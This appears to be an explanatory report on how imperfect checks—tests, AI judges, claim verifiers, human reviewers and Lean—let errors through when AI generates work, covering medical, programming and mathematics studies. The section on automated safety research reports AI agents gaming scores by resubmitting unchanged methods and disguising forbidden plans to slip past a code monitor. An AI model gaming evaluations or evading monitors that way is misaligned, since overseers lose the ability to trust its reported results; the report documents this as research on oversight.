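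When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often below 10, even if computing was free. Stroebl and colleagues explain this using a model with two kinds of task, easy and hard. For Llama 3.1 8B, they measured that 58% of tasks were easy and 42% were hard. Each try had an 87% chance of producing a correct program on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. The model assumes that the check accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With those values, the results for 100 tasks change over successive tries as follows.

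| Try | Easy tasks among those left | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Precision on this try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 55.9 | 11.0 | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 8.5 | 6.1 | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.8 | 3.9 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 38% |

The first try solves most of the easy tasks. By the third try, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and most of the programs that pass are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the user should stop after two tries. If the harm is twice the good, one try is best, and if it is more than about five times the good, the user shouldn't use the generator.

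The last three tries together add about 13 right programs and 12.5 wrong ones, so they lose value if accepting a wrong program does twice as much harm as accepting a right one does good. This loss is not visible in the overall precision after four tries, which is about 75% and looks acceptable at that ratio.

The best limit also varied between models, for reasons that Stroebl and colleagues couldn't identify. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with further tries, so the best limits were much higher, especially when errors did little harm. All of these models are old and the tasks are short, so the limits are unlikely to apply to a current system, and a user would have to measure them again.

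### A better generator can weaken the check

Stroebl and colleagues found that when programs passed the tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. For some of these models, a program that had passed was less likely to be right than an unchecked program by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so even unlimited tries could not match a single try by GPT-4o.

Iyengar repeated the analysis with the false-pass rate *f*, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it was higher for stronger models. Across 17 models on HumanEval, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the models by false-pass rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by ability (rank correlation 0.97). A second programming benchmark gave a similar result, as did a third, for which Iyengar ran 80,403 programs.

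The two findings are compatible. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and the tests accept every right program. Out of 1,000 programs, the weak model writes 900 wrong ones, of which about 14 pass, alongside 100 right ones. The strong model writes 150 wrong ones, of which about 47 pass, alongside 850 right ones. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are therefore wrong, against 5% of the strong model's, even though a wrong program from the strong model is 20 times as likely to pass. The strong model's errors are probably subtler because it no longer makes the mistakes that simple tests catch.

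An organisation that upgrades its generator will therefore probably see precision rise while its check becomes worse at catching the remaining errors.

Checks that give each answer a score are easier to repair because their cut-offs can be adjusted. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes using 19 reward models, which are AI models trained to score answers. With a fixed cut-off, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar adjusted the cut-offs so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, this happened under only 9 of the 19, about what one would expect by chance. A set of tests that a program either passes or fails has no cut-off, so somebody has to write better tests.

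Iyengar's general advice is to measure the generator and the check together on a small set of tasks with known answers, then calculate how many tries and checks to run. Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, plans made this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as "use the strongest model" or "check as much as possible", lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

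A check can also lower the success rate. An AI agent that made one attempt at each SWE-bench issue fixed 32.5% of them. When an AI check discarded the attempts it rated more likely wrong than right, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the check threw away some good repairs and the agent had no second try. A lenient check became worthwhile with two tries, and a stricter one with four or more. However, this measure counts a wrong repair as no worse than no repair. If wrong repairs do harm, the check could be worth using even for a single try.

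### When more judges lower precision

Iyengar tested whether a majority vote among several AI judges can make up for the unreliability of a single judge. Eight judges checked the answers that a Llama model gave to 500 competition mathematics problems. The judges made many of the same mistakes, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight.

A majority vote among judges makes a wrong answer less likely to pass if it fools only a few of them, but more likely to pass if it fools most. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of fooling a judge, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers. A very large panel accepts all of the first group and none of the second, so its false-pass rate is 60%. If judges either always or never accept a given right answer, the vote doesn't change the true-pass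 rate, which stays at 90% in the example. If 40% of all answers are right, precision falls from 56% to 50%.

A rise in the false-pass rate isn't enough by itself to lower precision, because the vote may also rescue right answers. Suppose instead that each right answer convinces a judge 60% of the time. A large panel then accepts every right answer, and precision rises from 46% to 53% even though more wrong answers pass. Asking *k* judges instead of one lowers the ceiling on success exactly when:

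*f*ₖ/*f*₁ > *t*ₖ/*t*₁

For a majority vote among *k* judges, *f*ₖ is the false-pass rate and *t*ₖ is the true-pass rate. Adding judges lowers precision when it multiplies the false-pass rate by a larger factor than the true-pass rate.

On the mathematics problems, real judges only just met this condition. Moving from one judgment to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. When Iyengar analysed the problems separately, the extra votes lowered the ceiling on 61% of them, but the average ceiling stayed at about 72%. The share of problems that the system got right changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, so the extra judgments mostly wasted money and did little harm.

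On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the condition didn't hold. Nine judgments cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, success rose by 4.8 points. But each judgment took as much compute as generating another answer, so using as many as possible was still a mistake. For a given compute budget, always using nine judgments did 3.8 points worse on average than the best plan, while always using one did 2.6 points worse.

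It is hard to guess in advance which case applies. Selecting answers by a combined score from many weak judges and reward models gave right answers to between 86% and 93% of the mathematics problems, far better than the vote. On GPQA, the same method was right on only about 43% of questions, slightly worse than using one judge.

### The price of a cheaper check

Companies that use AI to answer questions from documents often run a second system to check that the documents support each claim. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares two such checks on 495 claims that people had labelled, 297 as supported and 198 as not supported. One check was Jev, from TypeSafe, which returns only a verdict and a probability. The other was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which cost 187 times as much.

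Do Rosario and Atef also simulated a cascade, in which Jev classifies the claims for which its confidence is high and passes the rest to GPT-6 Astra. The table compares these arrangements with an ideal cascade that passes on exactly the claims Jev gets wrong. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, averaged over 11 sets of claims.

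| Arrangement | Balanced accuracy | False-pass rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Ideal cascade | 82.9% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The two checks have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Jev accepts more claims of both kinds. It accepts 243 of the 297 supported claims and 46 of the 198 unsupported ones, while GPT-6 Astra accepts 218 and 28. Jev therefore lets through 25 more supported claims and 18 more unsupported ones. Leaving price aside, GPT-6 Astra is better only if accepting an unsupported claim does at least 1.4 times as much harm as accepting a supported one does good. The price difference for all 495 claims is about $4.40, which matters little unless the volume is enormous or the claims are trivial.

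The cascade cost a third as much as GPT-6 Astra because it used that expensive check on only about 30% of the claims. Jev's confidence contributed little to the saving. When Do Rosario and Atef sent a similar share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random, the cost was $2.81 and the accuracy was 73.4%, too close to the cascade's to tell apart with a sample of this size.

A cascade has to identify which of the cheap check's verdicts are wrong, but Jev's probabilities are better at separating supported claims from unsupported ones than at identifying its own mistakes. Jev rates a supported claim higher than an unsupported one 87% of the time, but it assigns more confidence to a correct verdict than to a mistaken one only 72% of the time. Both checks were wrong on 66 claims, three times as many as one would expect if their mistakes were independent, and no cascade of the two can correct those errors.

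Cascades can also look better in published results than they will in use. Do Rosario and Atef got a balanced accuracy of 75.8% for only $1.62 when they chose the confidence cut-off on the same claims they used for scoring. The figures in the table use a cut-off chosen on other claims.

The authors have a commercial interest, since both work at CustomGPT.ai, which the first author founded and whose product includes claim verification. But another company makes the cheap check, the authors released all the predictions, and the comparison with random selection weakens the case for the cascade. The small sample is a bigger problem, because it is too small to rule out a difference of about four points in either direction between the cascade's accuracy and GPT-6 Astra's.

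### Safety research with a score

An AI system can also use checks to learn which of its research ideas worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in small language models. For example, some models agreed with whatever the user believed, and some said things they had privately indicated were false. Researchers already had benchmarks to measure each fault.

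Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on a fault at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. A separate AI monitor then checked the code for rule violations, such as using benchmark data. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and an evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks. All five agents could see the scores before trying again.

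This is resampling with feedback, so it carries the risk that a bad method will eventually get a good score. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks so that a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method improved the hidden score for all ten faults. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, for almost every fault, to simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

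For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. Computing for each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably contributed to it.

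Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Only the repeated submissions reached the top three, and none became a reported result. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the review that confirmed suspected cases, and a model may overlook tricks that it judges reasonable.

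The arrangement works only for faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare faults have no benchmark, so the agents would have no target. Faults that appear only after days of autonomous work would need far longer experiments, which would allow far fewer attempts.

### Safety research without a score

Somebody also has to decide which research is worth doing, usually before any experiment can help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make that decision. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated proposals that an AI model had written. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs in which one researcher, after discussing the proposals with a colleague, strongly preferred one of the two. The models had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

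Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the others ranged from about 41% to a little above chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Some models' estimates changed by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one.

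With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of any skill. The test may also have understated what the models can do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The results give this some support, since Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. None of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested at several settings improved as consistently.

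AI models do have some research judgment. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark from P-Zero Research, gives models a fixed problem in AI development and lets them design experiments, see the results and try again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4 times. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Designing an experiment and choosing a research direction are different skills, so comparing the two benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of having a score. But they fit the pattern in Chen and colleagues' results, where agents did well when they could see from each experiment whether they were getting closer.

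Experienced people aren't a very reliable check on the choice of direction either. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher had a strong and confident preference. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Even perfect agreement would show only that researchers like the same proposals, since nobody carried out the research to see which was better.

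## Experiments with human checkers

Many arrangements rely on a person to read and approve what an AI system produces. Like a program, a person has a false-pass rate, but a person's rate changes with how often errors turn up, what the AI has already suggested and how much time the person has. In the experiments below, it ranges from 7% to about 80%.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial baggage scans for target objects. Missing a target is in effect accepting a wrong proposal that the bag is safe. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

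Other researchers have since found this "low-prevalence effect" in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and cancers on mammograms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

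The effect can be even stronger when one kind of target is rare among many. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see.

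*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from other objects about as well, but become much more reluctant to report one. There was no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

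This reluctance is often reasonable. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of wrong proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to object, but no worse at telling right from wrong, until the miss rate reaches 30%, the standard bell-curve model implies that wrong rejections fall to about 2%. Among 1,000 proposals, 10 of them wrong, the reviewer now accepts 3 errors instead of 1 but rejects about 20 right proposals instead of 99. This reduces the total harm unless accepting an error does more than about 39 times as much harm as rejecting a right proposal. Accepting a typing mistake doesn't do that much harm, but missing a weapon or a tumour may.

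Researchers disagree somewhat about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that searchers get used to answering "nothing there" quickly, and that many misses disappear if they can correct an answer they have just given. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention. A button for correcting mistakes would help reviewers who answered too quickly, but not those who never noticed the error.

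### What a better generator does to its reviewers

When an organisation improves its generator, errors become rarer, so reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them. If errors become ten times rarer but reviewers miss three times the share, the number of errors that get through falls by a factor of only 3.3. The table shows this example for 10,000 proposals, then repeats the calculation with the miss rates from the 2005 experiment and the game.

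| Miss rates | Errors made | Share missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, before | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Example, after | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| 2005 experiment, before | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 2005 experiment, after | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Game, before | 150 | 8% | 12 |
| Game, after | 15 | 73% | 11 |

With the miss rates from the game, improving the generator tenfold achieves almost nothing. This case is extreme but relevant to the most serious kinds of error, which are often rare.

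Producing more output can also cancel out the improvement. In the first example, if an organisation responds to the better generator by producing ten times as much, it lets through 300 errors instead of 100, and its reviewers have ten times as much to read.

These figures come from people searching pictures, which is different from reading a report or a program. The effect may be weaker when people don't learn quickly whether their decisions were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers received feedback after every image, presumably because nearly all of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. Many reviewers of AI output receive no such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate their reluctance to object.

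### Deferring to the AI's answer

Some lawyers have filed invented citations without looking them up, but professionals who do read an AI's output also let many errors through. In 2025 Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edit them as they saw fit. Four drafts each contained an error: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed urgent signs of a blood clot, and a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child misidentified as a stomach bug.

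Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients missed, on average, two-thirds of the four errors in the drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Review therefore reduced the share of messages with one of these errors from 22% to about 15%. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts.

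The low-prevalence effect can't fully explain such a high false-pass rate, because 22% of the drafts contained errors, a high share compared with the search experiments. The sample was small. Every doctor also worked from drafts, so nobody knows how often they would have missed the blood clot when writing their own replies. The lack of that comparison matters less for the misspelt drug name, because the draft introduced that mistake.

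*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

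The gap between those figures includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. Whether the AI is useful overall depends on how often it is right. If the least experienced radiologists would have been right 70% of the time on their own, the AI would improve their average if more than about 83% of its suggestions were right. A reviewer who is very bad at catching the AI's errors can therefore still do better with the AI than without it.

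*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a comparison with unaided work. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), and incorrect advice lowered accuracy well below what the professionals achieved alone. Users also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, which is a problem because those are the answers that an organisation cannot check automatically and most needs a careful person to review.

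Experience helps checkers avoid undue deference to AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast-cancer assessments, more advanced training cut the odds of such deference to about a tenth. However, the study included only 20 trainee radiologists, who judged written descriptions instead of images. General training in AI may be less effective. The randomised trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received flawed advice with others who received error-free advice, and found that the flawed advice misled physicians despite their training.

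Doctors reject good advice as well. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may not have asked it the same questions, but they didn't get its full benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks.

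Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which a chatbot prepared assessments for specialists. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who received these assessments from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors probably didn't copy them wholesale. But the researchers didn't plant errors in the assessments, so the trial can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

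### The MASAI mammography trial

Swedish researchers tested AI with human checkers in a breast screening trial called MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. According to Lund University, it also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests, and those tests established whether a woman had cancer.

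Sánchez summarises the trial's first two analyses. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without it. About a quarter of the recalled women in either group had cancer, so later tests were needed to rule it out in the rest. False alarms affected 1.5% of women in both groups. Among all the women, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without it. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce.

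The researchers could not tell from those results how many cancers the AI and the radiologists had missed together. To find out, they had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported these cancers in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

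| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
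| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |

If we treat each mammogram as a proposal that the woman is healthy, the false-pass rate *f* was 19.5% with AI support and 26.2% without it, while the true-pass rate *t* was 98.5% in both groups. So AI support lowered *f* without lowering *t*, whereas a reviewer who merely becomes more willing to object lowers both.

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase the rate of interval cancers. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is within that margin. The result doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1.

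Sensitivity did rise significantly, but it is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if some of the extra ones would never have caused harm. Per 1,000 women, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some may have been harmless. It is mildly reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more often harmless. None of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

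MASAI's results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. They made roughly a quarter of the suggestions wrong to find out how radiologists react to bad advice, while MASAI measured how screening performed overall when radiologists used a working AI system with ordinary patients. The radiologists in MASAI may well have deferred to some wrong scores, but the gains elsewhere were larger. A false alarm led only to more tests. A low score for a mammogram that showed a cancer was more dangerous, because only one radiologist would then read it, but the count of interval cancers also reflects that error.

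The trial doesn't show what happens after years of use. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the patients they examined without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterward. Other changes during that period may explain some of the drop. But if reviewers lose the ability to find problems unaided, their false-pass rate will rise whenever the AI is wrong or unavailable.

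### When reviewing takes longer than doing the work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the AI evaluation organisation METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their usual work, each of about two hours, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would shorten them by 24%, and afterwards still believed that it had shortened them by 20%.

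The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all said they had to modify it. One spent at least an hour on an AI solution before discarding it and writing the code by hand. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the programmers' time. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes, so the work would still have been slower with AI even if this had taken no time. Prompting the AI, waiting for it and abandoning failed attempts also took time.

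If the programmer makes one attempt with the AI and does the work by hand when it fails, AI saves time only if:

time per attempt < share accepted × (time by hand − time to clean up)

The time per attempt includes prompting, waiting and reviewing. Suppose a piece of code takes 20 minutes to write by hand, the programmer accepts 44% of the AI's versions, and an accepted version needs 5 minutes of cleaning up. Each attempt must then take less than 6.6 minutes for the AI to save time. The limit is low for somebody who knows a project very well, because they can write the code quickly themselves. This fits the trial, in which AI tended to slow programmers down more on tasks they knew well.

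The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025, which programmers have since replaced with much better ones. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits finished 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

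These estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, and some people refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made the time per task hard to define. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer show by how much.

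Doctors have less to gain from checking drafted replies to patients, because they can often write a short reply quickly themselves. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real clinics used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), based on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, reports that doctors can lose time correcting drafts.

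A badly placed generator can add reviewing work for no benefit. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health workers in New York City, where an AI system drafted a reply to every message. Since 80% of the messages received no reply, at most about 20% of the drafts could be useful.

Time savings are also hard to interpret unless somebody measures the false-pass rate. In the study by Biro and colleagues, the doctors who sent faulty drafts unchanged presumably finished quickly. If they had looked up every drug name and reconsidered every diagnosis, they might have caught the errors but lost the time the drafts were meant to save.

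### Remedies for inattentive review

Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. Researchers have made people wait before answering, split each picture in half, and used eye tracking to show people which parts they had not yet looked at. None of this reduced the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Recording people on video improved their performance generally, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare.

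The effect did disappear when researchers asked people to pick the object in every picture that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. The equivalent for an AI-written report would be to ask the reviewer to pick the report's most doubtful sentence. But somebody then has to decide whether that sentence is wrong, and the effect returned when researchers added a similar second decision to the experiment.

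Planting known targets works better. Airports already project fictitious weapons into images of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. The researchers added 50 pictures with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones, which gave the students a third more pictures to check. After each planted target, the students were told where it was. In a version with eye tracking and 32 students, the share of real targets missed fell by about a quarter, from 32.0% to 24.4%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

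The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at letters that resembled the more common planted target, which may explain the difference. If an organisation plants misspelt drug names in AI drafts, its reviewers may therefore become good at catching those but still overlook blood clots.

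Planted cases may also add little when there is already a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram. Making reviewers more suspicious can also cause false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual bias, making people too ready to report a cancer.

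Sánchez suggests that doctors form their own opinion before they see the AI's, but says the proposal still needs testing. In theory, this should make the doctor's errors more independent of the AI's. But the doctor still does all the original work, so the AI can improve the decision without saving the doctor any time. In some laboratory experiments, having two people search the same pictures reduced the low-prevalence effect, but in others it didn't.

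Showing the AI's reasons isn't a dependable remedy either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Highlighting the passages most likely to be wrong is more promising, since MASAI used risk scores and marks similarly. But Sánchez found that radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when an AI failed to mark a cancer, which suggests that people search less carefully where nothing is marked.

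Highlighting therefore helps only if it covers enough of the errors. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of errors without highlighting, but with it misses 10% of those in marked passages and 70% of those elsewhere. If the marks cover 8 of 10 errors, the reviewer misses about 2.2 instead of 3. If they cover only 5, the reviewer misses about 4, which is worse than with no highlighting. At these miss rates, the marks have to cover more than two-thirds of the errors to reduce the number missed.

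## Records of AI proofs in mathematics

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists many of them on a website that records which are still open. In 2026 several groups used AI systems to try to solve problems on this list. Some groups had mathematicians read the proofs, while others accepted only proofs that the proof assistant Lean had checked. I know of no group that ran both checks on the same large batch, so any comparison is rough, but the records show how much work each check takes and what it misses.

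### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may differ from the intended one. Jiang, Liang and colleagues stress in *From Solvers to Research* (2026) that passing this check also doesn't show that the result is new or important.

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a theorem stated incorrectly. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so writing "for all natural numbers" makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will process the false statement without an error, but nobody will be able to prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because then a proof exists and Lean will accept it.

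The risk of a bug in the kernel is also real. Lean's chief architect published a post-mortem on one in August 2026.

Until recently, this check took more work than most mathematicians could put in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The Xena Project post describes looking at the code at Anthropic's request. A personal computer ran out of memory trying to compile it, and the job took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That is a lot of computing for a Lean check, but it still uses machine time instead of a mathematician's.

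### Proofs that experts have to read

In January 2026 Google DeepMind reported a search through 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website marked as open. An AI system wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and an AI filter discarded most of the weak ones. Experts then judged the remaining candidates for correctness and novelty. Thirteen of the 700 problems, just under 2%, remained after this review.

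Not all of the 13 are new proofs. Jiang and colleagues note that the study counts contributions that draw on existing literature separately from other progress. Learning that somebody solved a problem decades ago is useful to whoever maintains the list, but it is little evidence of how often the AI can prove something new.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the First Proof project, which gives a better idea of the work that expert reading involves. Mathematicians contributed problems they had solved but never published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and received 39 submissions. Thirty experts reviewed them, two or three per submission, for a total of 78 to 117 reviews. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

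Unlike Lean, the referees could assess novelty, exposition and citations, and they could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. But their judgements were subjective, and the organisers will need a similar effort for every new system they test. Larger searches have the same difficulty. *Bolzano* (2026) reports four automated experiments with 3,800 attempts at open questions from research papers, and people had to assess the resulting mathematics.

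### Proofs that Lean can reject

A later Google DeepMind search, by Tsoukalas and colleagues, avoided most of the reading by requiring formal proofs. The system attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then written in Lean, and resolved nine (2.5%). Adamczewski and Bloom went through the nine individually. The nine statements cover seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants, and only four of the seven are unambiguously resolved. The answer to a fifth depends on what "density" means. The system disproved the statement under one interpretation and proved it under another, while a third interpretation remains open. The last two problems are still open, since the system settled two of three parts of one and only a variant of the other.

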